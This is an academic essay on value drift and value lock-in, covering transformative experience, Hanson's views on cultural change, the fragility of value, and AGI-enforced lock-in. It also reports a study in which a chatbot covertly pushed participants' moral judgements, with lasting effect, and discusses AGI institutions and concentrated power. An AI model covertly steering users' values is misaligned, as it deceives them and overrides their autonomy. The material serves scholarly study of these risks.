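Even if a later generation is free to undo its ancestors' decisions, it will judge them by values that those decisions helped to form. Suppose engineers took away the capacity for grief. People today might see this as a terrible loss. Their great-grandchildren might pity us for having grieved, as we pity people who died of smallpox, and thank the engineers. Neither group need be wrong about the facts, because they disagree about what matters. Each would recommend its own values as the standard, so anyone deciding on such a change must also decide whose values to judge it by.

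### Why later approval proves little

The descendants seem to have the better claim to judge the change, since they will live with the result and know what it is like. But Carlsmith gives a reason to discount their approval: almost anybody is glad that the process that made them didn't make someone with different values instead, so such approval shows little about whether the change was good. Suppose that by some horrible mistake we brought about a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They would be glad that we hadn't steered the future's values more carefully, because more careful steering would have led to less suffering.

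We would learn much more from their regret than from their approval. If people without grief concluded, by their new standards, that the change had been a mistake, we should take them very seriously, because we would expect those standards to favor it. They could also report facts, such as whether they still visit sick friends or stay married, which we could weigh by our own standards.

Our approval of ourselves is open to the same doubt. Our values also came from a process, and we would probably be pleased with them whatever they were. A human's approval of human nature is therefore no better evidence than a posthuman's approval of posthuman nature. This is a reason for modesty about our values, but we can't set them aside, because we would have nothing left to judge by.

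### Choosing to become someone else

People face a smaller version of the problem in their own lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes the standards by which you judge it. Becoming a parent is a common example. A woman who doesn't want children may hear that most mothers are glad they had them. But motherhood may have changed what those women care about, so she can't simply treat their gladness as a reason to have children herself. Paul asks whether she should give more weight to the preferences she has now or to those she would have afterwards.

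In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Blackford (2021) applies this to radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond their present limits. He credits Agar with the point that someone might choose enhancement for bad reasons, and wrongly by their values at the time, yet be glad of it later. Blackford adds that a country might adopt a policy whose results its citizens would have rejected in advance but might later welcome because the policy had changed their standards.

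He doesn't think this should paralyse anyone. People join the army or train as doctors knowing that their priorities will change, and most of us value some openness to such changes. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for one form of such change, in which a person works towards a value she so far grasps only dimly. Someone might listen to classical music every evening because she hopes to love it one day. Her present values support the effort, even though she can't yet see everything good about the music.

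Unlike an aspiring doctor, who has met doctors, someone considering radical enhancement has never met a radically enhanced person, because nobody has. Blackford therefore thinks choosing radical enhancement now would be closer to what Callard calls adventure, as when a young American sets off for Europe to "find herself". He describes the choice as "doubly unknown", because it would transform people in ways no one has yet observed. Bostrom's appeal to what we would want if we were better informed faces the same difficulty.

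Like Bostrom, Blackford recommends going gradually, with regular pauses to take stock. This would catch accidents and side effects, but it is less good at catching gradual changes in the standards people judge by, because the people who take stock after the fifth step will have the values that the first four steps gave them. It would help if some people stayed unaltered and could say what they thought the others had lost. They would be judging by the old values, but at least somebody would still hold those values and understand them.

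### Kinds of value change

Some changes of value are much easier than others for the earlier person to accept. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Value replacement: a new value takes the place of an old one about the same thing. A woman who used to eat meat comes to think that animals matter morally, and stops.
- Value development: a person gains a value without losing one. A man who has always admired courage comes to admire compassion too.
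- Value refinement: a person comes to hold a more detailed version of a value. A woman who thought honesty meant not saying false things decides that it also forbids misleading people with true ones.

The woman who refined her idea of honesty can tell her younger self that she still cares about the same thing. Someone who has lost a value would find that harder to say. Radical enhancement could involve all three kinds of change, so knowing that people's values would change isn't enough to judge it. Posthumans would be continuing one of our values if they extended our concern for strangers to more creatures, but not if they had stopped caring about strangers.

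Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently. Otherwise the person may just be discovering a value that was there all along. She imagines a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to support a state monopoly on force because it keeps the peace. Either adult could claim to have worked out what the child really cared about. This makes it hard to judge a change by what earlier people would have thought after reflection, because there may be no single answer.

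Someone could object that only shallow values change. A man who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when he learns that it is empty, but he still likes chocolate. Perhaps a person who learns to love poetry has likewise found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann agrees that some values, such as not wanting to be hungry, are much less likely to change than others. But she thinks it is unrealistic to suppose that all of a person's future values are already present in childhood, since people keep meeting situations they had never imagined. For example, people in 1800 had no opinion, even a hidden one, about whether it is acceptable to read a partner's text messages.

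### Hanson's challenge

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Robin Hanson argues that our descendants will probably come to have values very unlike ours even if nobody builds advanced AI. He relies on three assumptions:

1. Human beings can take on a very wide range of cultures, as anthropologists have shown.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
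3. That pace is likely to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If the change comes soon enough, some of us may live alongside these strange descendants, who will be more powerful than we are. Hanson suspects that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. To the extent that those changes were progress, he attributes it partly to our ancestors not foreseeing them.

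In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson defended this view. Hanson said ancient people would dislike, among other things, that we no longer worship their gods, honour our family lines or respect our elders, and that we care more about romance than about devotion to family. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that a core of values, such as enjoying happiness, had lasted beneath these changes. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

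Hanson also asked Grace how general a value has to be before its loss matters. A person might not mind if everyone forgot a certain song, as long as people still liked hip hop. She might let hip hop go if people still liked music, or even let music go if they enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that if you value something, you have a reason to preserve it at whatever level of generality you value it. That is a fair answer, but many people have never had to decide what their level is, and they might disagree with their neighbours about it.

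In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson adds that reason has had "only a modest influence" on how human values have changed, and that no unalterable human core will limit future changes. So he asks why people worry so much more about artificial descendants than about biological ones, and his answer is partiality. He notes that people who favour their own race or nation tend to think badly of outsiders' motives and to believe that each group has a fixed essence. He finds that people who fear AI hold similar beliefs, with humans as the insiders.

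This is weak evidence of prejudice. Hanson himself says that seeing differences can cause partiality, and that partiality can cause people to see differences. Someone who concluded from good evidence that certain machines were dangerous would also think badly of their motives. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the claim that the AIs will share human values. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people if machines held most of the power.

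Hanson's evolutionary argument has a different fault, which is that it treats evolutionary success as the reason to support our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that AIs will be our descendants because they will inherit our culture, and that natural selection favours creatures who support their descendants, however strange. He thinks fighting AIs as if they were invading aliens would therefore be an evolutionary mistake, and compares it to keeping everyone on Earth for fear that people in space might one day outnumber us. But a father doesn't love his daughter in order to spread his genes or his culture, and if he learned that his distant heirs would enjoy torture, their large numbers wouldn't comfort him.

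Hanson himself has since become more worried about cultural change. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he observes that people are terrified of mind control, because someone whose deepest values have changed won't want to change them back. Yet whole communities freely copy new values from prestigious people. In his own lifetime he has seen religion, patriotism and militarism decline, and acceptance of homosexuality grow. He says that people knew the arguments for the new values decades ago and rejected them. This suggests that something besides the arguments determined when people listened to them. The arguments may still have been good, since people can take a long time to listen to a good one.

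*Why Modernist Value Changes?* complicates the claim that reason did little. Hanson listed sixteen possible causes of modern changes in values and ran polls on which mattered most, though he would have preferred to ask historians if he could have afforded it. Declining belief in the supernatural scored highest, at 100, followed by growing confidence in rational analysis, at 85. Hanson himself concludes that people trusted reasoning about values too much and are now drifting into cultures that function badly. So he might say that people changed a great deal because they trusted reasoning, rather than because they reasoned well.

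He now seems to judge cultures partly by whether they help societies survive and spread, which is a third standard alongside our values and our descendants' values. We can use it to recognize when a culture is about to collapse, but not to decide whether a culture is good, because many cruel societies have lasted for centuries.

### Moral judgements after five minutes with a chatbot

An experiment can isolate one influence on moral judgement from the many that act together in history. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people, mostly young adults, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. For each scene, they rated how immoral the act was, from 1 (not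 at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved, then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again.

In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to move the person's rating without saying so. For ratings above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. For ratings below 5, it stressed factors such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes again.

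| Conversation | People compared | Immorality before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people appear in the second row because the others who returned had not rated any of the discussed scenes low enough. Psychologists often report such shifts as Cohen's d, which measures them in standard deviations. They usually call a d of 0.8 large. For leniency, d was 0.83 just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness, it was 1.58 and then more than 2. On the nine-point scale, people moved about half a point towards leniency and a little over one point towards strictness. The neutral chats produced no significant change. Arguments for leniency had no reliable effect on views about punishment,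 and arguments for strictness had a reliable effect on them only at the follow-up.

The immediate shifts are fairly convincing, but it is less clear how much of the change lasted. People who give a very high or low rating often give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found that high and low ratings held steady over a five-minute neutral chat. By the follow-up, however, high ratings from the neutral rounds had also fallen, so some of the lasting leniency may have come from this ordinary tendency towards moderation. The neutral chats also never touched on the scenes, so they don't rule out that some people would have moderated their first answers after five minutes of thinking about the scenes, even if nobody had pushed them.

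Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because people can find a chatbot likeable and still notice that it is trying to influence them.

The chatbot did give reasons, and a sensible person might well take them into account. But a simple rule determined which reasons each person heard, so two people whose first ratings fell on opposite sides of 5 would have heard opposite cases about the same teacher and the same ruler. Their new ratings depended on the rule as well as on what the teacher had done. By the definition of drift used here, the change in their ratings was at least partly drift, even if every sentence the chatbot produced was reasonable.

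These results don't transfer easily to changes over centuries. Teng and colleagues chose scenes that people had rated near the middle of the scale, where opinions have room to move, and none of the participants had to act on their ratings. Nobody came to think that cruelty was good. Over a century, people hear many conflicting opinions, and they can discuss them with each other and change their minds back. If most people took advice from a few systems that all favored similar views, small shifts might add up, but a follow-up after two weeks can't show whether they would. The experiment supports Hanson's claim that values can change for poor reasons, but it doesn't measure how much of the change since ancient times happened that way.

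### Whether Aristotle would have come round

Even if Hanson is right about the past, it isn't obvious what we should conclude. He asks whether we're glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that of course we are, just as the lovers of suffering would be glad we left them alone. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more Greek.

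On a traditional view, abolishing slavery was right even by the standards of some people who defended it. Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature. If someone explained to him why nobody is by nature another person's property, he might come to agree. In that case, had he prevented later people from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. This is plausible partly because his view depended on a factual error, that some people lack the ability to reason about how to live. The opinions of the slaves in Greece also count, and they could surely have seen the merits of abolition without much philosophical argument.

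Hanson can't easily accept this comforting story, because he denies that reason had much to do with the changes. He seems committed to saying that many Greeks would be horrified by our values even if they understood them fully. Carlsmith points out that if we follow the Greeks' example and leave the future alone, we should expect a future that would horrify us even after full reflection. It is hard to see why that would be good, so someone who cares how the future goes seems to have a reason to influence it more.

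In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson answers that trying to reduce this risk is neither feasible nor fair, and that our ancestors took the same risk with us. But they hardly chose to take it, so we don't owe them thanks for restraint. Carlsmith remarks that nobody knows how hard the Greeks tried to control the future, or how far they succeeded. Many parents in every age have done their best to make their children keep the old customs, and we may be lucky that they failed.

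Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson much the same, arguing that a Greek who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop once he saw that there were none. Hanson replied that people don't hold most of their attitudes to marriage, war or death for practical reasons. Mowshowitz and Hanson may both be right about different cases. An Athenian father might come to accept the end of slavery but never accept that his daughter may choose her own husband. So it makes more sense to apply the test to one change at a time than to ask whether the Greeks would approve of the modern world.

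Another problem with the test is that we can't question Aristotle. We have to imagine what he would say after thinking carefully, and we are likely to imagine him agreeing with us. People who want to alter humanity could just as easily imagine that we would agree with them. Such a prediction is more believable when someone can point to a particular false belief the earlier person held, or a conflict between two of that person's values, that would change their mind.

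### How much a small difference could cost

Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could be nearly worthless. On his view, even a small difference between our descendants' values and ours could make their world much worse by our standards. If future beings shared all our values except our dislike of boredom, they might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. If they lacked only our wish to be in touch with reality, they might spend their lives in pleasant simulations. And if they didn't care about consciousness, they might build a busy, successful civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

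A more general argument uses a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Let U be how good a possible future is by our values, and V how good it is by slightly different ones. Among the futures we are used to thinking about, U and V rise and fall together. An extremely powerful agent, however, would choose the future with the highest V from a vast range that nobody has considered. If U and V are unrelated out there, knowing that V is at its maximum tells us nothing about U, so

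E(U | V is at its maximum) ≈ E(U),

where E(U) is the average of U over all the possibilities. Since most possible arrangements of matter are of no value to anyone, we should expect almost nothing.

Scott Alexander compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which one you take, but further on the lines split, and one ends at Richmond and another at Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories can likewise agree about nearly every ordinary case. A utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and one who only wants to minimise suffering would both fund a hospital. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty of life.

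Grace doubts that small errors usually look like Yudkowsky's examples. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose is hardly a face, but programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Descendants who learned their values from us might likewise get many details slightly wrong without dropping boredom or consciousness altogether. The mathematical argument also holds only if U and V diverge completely and someone pursues V with enormous power and nothing to restrain them. People with somewhat different values who have to live together don't usually pursue their values that far.

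### Whether other people are to be feared too

Carlsmith takes the idea of fragile value further than Yudkowsky does, to see where it leads. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience forever or to live in a simulation. If such preferences ruin the future when a machine has them, they should also ruin it when a person with unlimited power has them, because the argument about U and V isn't specific to machines. Each of us should therefore fear almost everyone else's values, unless people would come to agree after enough reflection, which Carlsmith says nobody has shown.

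The same problem arises within one person, because a person's own values change too. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might slightly but permanently change what you care about. Strictly speaking, you could then trust only your present self, and would need to become dictator of the universe before your values changed. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but anyone who accepts the argument about machines has to explain why it doesn't apply to people.

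One reply is that people's values include wanting others to get what they want. Part of what I want is for you to have what you want, so I would have a reason to find out what you cared about even if I became very powerful. This reply works only for people who would still care about others after gaining that much power, and history gives some reason to doubt that people would.

Carlsmith suggests that we are really afraid of what anyone would do with total power. People have never all had the same values, and they have got along partly through laws and checks on one another. A reader of his gave the example of people who each want plenty of good food and don't care whether others starve. Their goals conflict, but they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everybody. None of them needs to control the machine, as long as it feeds them too. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power is not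 enough, since a stable balance among creatures who care only about paperclips and staples would be little comfort. Those who care about good things need enough power to protect those things.

Matthew Barnett, another reader, challenged the fear more directly. He took it to imply that each additional powerful being with different values makes the world worse for us. If so, ordinary population growth should be bad for us, because each new person has different values and reduces our share of power. Yet Barnett doubted that we would be better off, even in selfish terms, on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, because more people means more trade and invention. He thought that growing to 80 billion people and human-level AIs could also benefit us, even if nine in ten were AIs, unless the AIs were warlike or united against us.

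A critic answered that ordinary people have a lot in common. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air, and most people care at least a little about strangers. Population growth would be a disaster if every new person were a ruthless liar who would steal whenever he could get away with it. Barnett replied that society already runs mostly on self-interest. Bakers sell bread to make a living, and even a selfish person usually has good reason to obey the law, because others will stop dealing with someone who cheats them. But that holds only if others can catch and punish a cheater, which they could not do if he were far stronger than all of them together.

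Another critic argued that a growing population may make us richer this century, but that a slower path might eventually bring the same wealth and let our values shape more of the future. Barnett said that without rapid progress he would die, and that he doesn't care much about living on through descendants. He would rather live in an America with 1950s values and four times today's income per person than in the America of the 2020s.

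That preference shows that his argument is about how well his own life would go among people with other values, and trade and law may be enough to make it go very well. Yudkowsky is asking what the world will contain long after any of us could benefit from it. A woman might live comfortably among 80 billion strangers, with all her rights protected, and still care very much what they did with the galaxy after her death.

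## What each view implies for locking in values

Someone who cares what strangers do with the galaxy after her death might want to decide it while she is alive. Until now she would have had little hope of succeeding, because heirs reinterpret wills and parliaments amend constitutions. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks advanced AI could change this. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the main moral priorities of our time, and treats value lock-in as one of the greatest dangers to that future.

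### Why MacAskill wants to keep the glass soft

MacAskill compares history to molten glass in a passage that Schliesser (2022) quotes and criticises in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. He says that society can still take many shapes, but the glass may cool and set, and the result could be beautiful or deformed. His example is China, where rival philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought and any of several might have prevailed. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, Chinese thought could still change, but much less easily. MacAskill believes the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools. Writing allowed ideas to influence people for thousands of years, and he thinks AI could extend that to millions of years.

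According to *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill thinks that we should push for open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but that removing the risk altogether would be better. He doesn't conclude that we should hurry to lock in our own values. Robin Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), quotes MacAskill's ideal of a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps many centuries long, in which people work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill would also encourage political experiments, protect free speech and stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from taking over a market.

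Such protections would themselves have to last. People must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. For example, a school founder who wanted pupils to argue freely might have to state in the deed that no head teacher could ever abolish the debating society.

### How an institution could keep its values

The most detailed account of how a lock-in might work is by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to attempt it. Their case has three parts:

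1. People could store complicated values for millions of years without losing any detail.
2. An institution run by AGI could go on pursuing those values faithfully.
3. If the institution were far stronger than everyone else, nobody on Earth could overthrow it.

Storing values accurately is the easy part of locking them in. Suppose someone keeps three copies of a record, and each has a one in a thousand chance of developing an error in a particular place before the next check. If the copies fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong in that place is about three in a million, and otherwise the majority can correct any error. The copies therefore shouldn't all be in one building. The founders could also store whole minds instead of rules, and consult them about cases nobody had foreseen.

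Keeping an active institution faithful to its founders' values is harder, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change what it wants. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult decision. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders and compare their verdicts, or have copies that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot. If an argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could keep all of them away from it, or even halt progress in philosophy. A good reason to fear this method is that it would preserve the founders' values even if they were incoherent.

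The third part of the case is that a world government with AGI could avoid what ended or changed past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. Other regimes changed when a leader died, when a new technology favoured different values, or when the army joined a coup. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AGI doesn't age, and machines built to be loyal would not join a coup. Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident about storage and defence than about values staying the same while the AIs learn. Their argument also requires a partial solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. But the institution they describe could use slow and expensive methods, since it would have no competitors.

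They define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This covers more than cases where values stop changing, since an event can settle where values will end up while they are still changing.

Finnveden and his co-authors add that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 1% per century, the probability of not having entered a stable state after n centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after ten thousand years and less than 1% after fifty thousand. A society that wants to avoid a stable state for very long therefore has to keep reducing the risk, because declining to lock anything in isn't enough.

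### Altered people as a means of lock-in

MacAskill returned to the subject in a series of essays called *Better Futures*. One of them, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, answers the objection that the effects of what we do now will fade over time unless humanity dies out. He argues that history's turbulence doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before it settles in one slot. He estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

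The essay describes seven mechanisms that could make values or power last. The doubts in the table come partly from MacAskill and partly from his critics.

| Mechanism | What it requires | A doubt about whether it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions run by AGI | AI that keeps its goals, and the power to enforce them | Learning may change the goals |
| Immortality | Digital minds, or medicine that stops ageing | People who live longer may change their minds |
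| Designing new beings | Control over what AIs or children will want | Designers may disagree or make mistakes |
| Strong self-modification | Precise control over one's own beliefs and desires | Many people may not want to fix theirs |
| Technological maturity | Discovery of nearly everything there is to discover | Values can also change for other reasons |
| Concentrated power | A ruler or alliance with no serious rivals | The rulers may give up power or fall out |
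| Defence that beats attack | Technology that lets weak powers hold their territory | In the past, attackers have always caught up |

Altering human nature could lock in values in two ways. If people could choose what their children and their machines will want, a dictator could design subjects who loved him, so he would not need secret police. Parents in a free country might also make sure that their children never questioned the morals of the day. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views take over. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, moral progress could stop once each generation can make the next one share its views.

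Adults might do something similar to themselves. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it permanent. A man who made himself want to obey his teacher could also make himself want never to lose that desire.

Human nature is one of the main obstacles to a permanent orthodoxy, because parents die and children disobey them. Someone determined to establish such an orthodoxy has a strong reason to alter these traits. People who defend human nature are therefore not the natural allies of people who want to lock in today's values. Fukuyama's point that human selfishness limits what a regime can do to people supports, in this respect, keeping values open.

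MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin before the technology to make it permanent exists. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would last 10,230 years, but the leaders would have to succeed every time. If each period had a 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. So the argument works only if the risk of failure keeps shrinking as the periods grow. The risk could shrink if the leaders' technology improves, but doubling the periods doesn't guarantee that it will.

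### Whether it would really last

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but people keep rewriting it, and it decays when they don't. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Hanson thinks lock-in would require a single power with stable values to take over everything, and he is sceptical of the usual story in which one AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the world. Even a power that ruled Earth would probably meet aliens in about a billion years.

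His examples are good evidence against lock-in by accident, but weaker evidence against lock-in by an institution designed for it. The proposed safeguards include regularly consulting an exact copy of the founder about whether the directors have strayed, which no firm can do. These safeguards might still fail, since nobody has run such an institution for even a decade. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

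Schliesser points out that the lock-in argument he considers requires most of the world's great powers to agree to set up an institution that could lock in values, which would take something close to world peace. MacAskill's later essay describes how lock-in could happen without that agreement. If AI speeds up its own development, a country with a small lead might soon become strong enough to act without the others' consent. Rivalry between great powers would prevent lock-in by treaty, but it might make lock-in by conquest more likely.

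Schliesser also notes that the Hundred Schools of Thought flourished during the Warring States period. He thinks the absence of an empire helps diversity, though he doesn't think diversity requires war. People who want values to stay open should therefore study the institutions that prevent empires, which he says MacAskill neglects. Hanson similarly objects that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might bring about the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. This seems the most serious problem with MacAskill's own remedy, because a world body that could limit a country's population growth could probably control much else that the country does.

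A lock-in doesn't have to last for a billion years to be important. One that lasted ten thousand years would cover several hundred generations.

### Whether good values need better people

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values can lock in, but doubt that longtermist ones will. MacAskill is optimistic about the future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake and hardly ever do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu grant this, but reply that harm is much easier to cause than benefit. On any given day, anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people, but almost nobody could save as many. Living bodies and ecosystems need many parts to work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. Even if nobody wants a terrible future, people could bring one about by mistake, or as a side effect of helping themselves and their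 families.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that longtermism could be locked in globally only if it became a leading ideal around the world. They think this is unlikely, because people care most about themselves, those close to them and the near future. MacAskill himself admits that he took a long time to accept longtermism. Persson and Savulescu therefore think that safeguarding the future requires moral enhancement, including biological changes that make people less partial. They add that people may need to become better at predicting the consequences of their actions. On this view, locking in good values requires altering human nature.

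This is probably too strong. The mechanisms in *AGI and Lock-in* don't depend on most people sharing an ideal. A small group with loyal machines could impose impartial rules on a very partial population, though the population might reasonably call it tyranny. Partial people can also support impartial institutions. A woman who would like to give her nephew a job may still vote for fair hiring laws, because other applicants also have relatives who would favor them.

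Another problem for moral enhancement is that unenhanced people would have to choose it, pay for it and decide who receives it, and Persson and Savulescu don't trust these people to look after strangers. If unenhanced people can do this fairly, they are more trustworthy than Persson and Savulescu suggest. But perhaps they need only manage a small first enhancement, and the slightly less partial people who result could manage the next one.

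Those who want to conserve human nature could repeat Fukuyama's warning that bad traits come with good ones, since partiality is found both in a father who loves his own children and in a minister who gives contracts to his friends. But if Persson and Savulescu are right, anyone who refuses moral enhancement for this reason may have to give up hope that concern for the distant future will ever become permanent.

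### Whether our values deserve to last

Anyone who wants to strengthen a value or make it permanent should first ask whether it is a good one. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine an evolutionary reason to doubt that our values are good. They focus mainly on which values to give AI, but the doubt applies to any attempt to lock in values.

They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab is in fact native there), but you are no longer justified in holding it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats moral values in the same way:

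1. Natural selection did much to shape our values.
2. Natural selection doesn't track moral truth.
3. Therefore our values are unjustified.

Local versions of the argument cast doubt on only some values, such as the wish for revenge or the belief that humans matter more than other animals, while global versions cast doubt on all values. Dale and Saad consider the global versions the least plausible and say that all such arguments are extremely controversial. If the most ambitious version were right, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values were correct. The argument would then favor neither keeping values open nor locking them in, because neither side could say what would count as an improvement.

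The local versions are more useful. For example, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not universal benevolence. This would suit Persson and Savulescu's position well. But Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to distrust speciesism because it comes from our tribal instincts, and then also rejects warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. A human reformer could make the same mistake.

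These arguments also pose some difficulty for anti-realists. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after full reflection. A man who believes that wasting food is always wrong might drop the belief if he learned how evolution had produced it, and then his belief would have been false by the anti-realist's own standard.

Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to AI, which roughly means giving weight to several moral views instead of relying on one. Their doubts about inherited values are a reason to keep values open to correction, but not to let them drift, because we have no more reason to expect competition and chance to track moral truth than natural selection.

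### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows how people who agree on the facts can disagree about lock-in. Let P be the value of a future in which we lock in our present values. If we stay open instead, there is a probability p of guided change, the kind that we would endorse on reflection, which leads to a future worth G. Otherwise values drift, and the future is worth D. Someone who cares only about the expected result should lock in when

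P > pG + (1 − p)D.

If G is greater than D, staying open is better whenever p is above (P − D)/(G − D). The numbers below are invented, and 100 represents the best future anyone in the example hopes for.

One person, like Shiller, counts good lives wherever they occur. She thinks locking in present values would lead to a fairly good future, worth 60. She values guided change at 100 and drift at 40, since many descendants would still enjoy their lives if values drifted. If p is the probability of guided change, staying open is worth 100p + 40(1 − p), which is more than 60 when p is above 1/3.

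A second person agrees except about drift. She thinks a future shaped by changes we would never endorse is worth nothing, as it might be if Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile. With D at 0, she needs p to be above 3/5.

The third person regards human nature as a limit. He expects that even well-guided change will eventually carry people past it, so he values G at only 50 and D at 0. Staying open can never be worth more than 50 to him, so he prefers to lock in values, however wise the change would be.

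| Evaluator | G | D | Stays open if P = 60 | Stays open if P = 30 | Stays open if P = 60 and openness adds a 10% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives count wherever they are | 100 | 40 | p above 1/3 | Always | p above 4/9 |
| Unendorsed change is worthless | 100 | 0 | p above 3/5 | p above 3/10 | p above 2/3 |
| Human nature is a limit | 50 | 0 | Never | p above 3/5 | Never |

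If p is 1/2, the first evaluator stays open and the second locks in. Locking in is worth 60 to both, but staying open is worth 70 to the first and 50 to the second. They hope for the same future and agree on the odds of reaching it, and disagree only about how bad it would be not to reach it.

The column for P = 30 shows what happens if our present values contain serious errors, as Dale and Saad worry they do. The third evaluator now prefers to stay open if p is above 3/5, although he still thinks human nature is a limit. He can be very sure that people should remain human and much less sure that people today are right about punishment or animals. But the evaluators' estimates of G and D also come from values that may be mistaken, so they might change too.

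In the last column, an open world has a 10% chance of dying out, perhaps because rival powers go on building weapons, and a locked-in world has none. The first evaluator then multiplies 40 + 60p by 0.9, and the result is above 60 only when p is above 4/9. If both worlds had the same risk, her threshold would still be 1/3. It isn't obvious which world would be safer, since a single world government might prevent wars but would leave nobody outside it to recover from its mistakes.

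In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses illustrative numbers that he says are close to his views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but the future that follows will be only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach. Removing the risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 points out of 100. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, or 36 times as much. He accepts that improving the future may be much harder than preventing catastrophe, so the comparison doesn't show where to spend money. But if locking in our present values would also secure only 10 points out of 100, even the second evaluator should stay open whenever p is above 1/10. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and that committing now to one vision of them would be "a great mistake".

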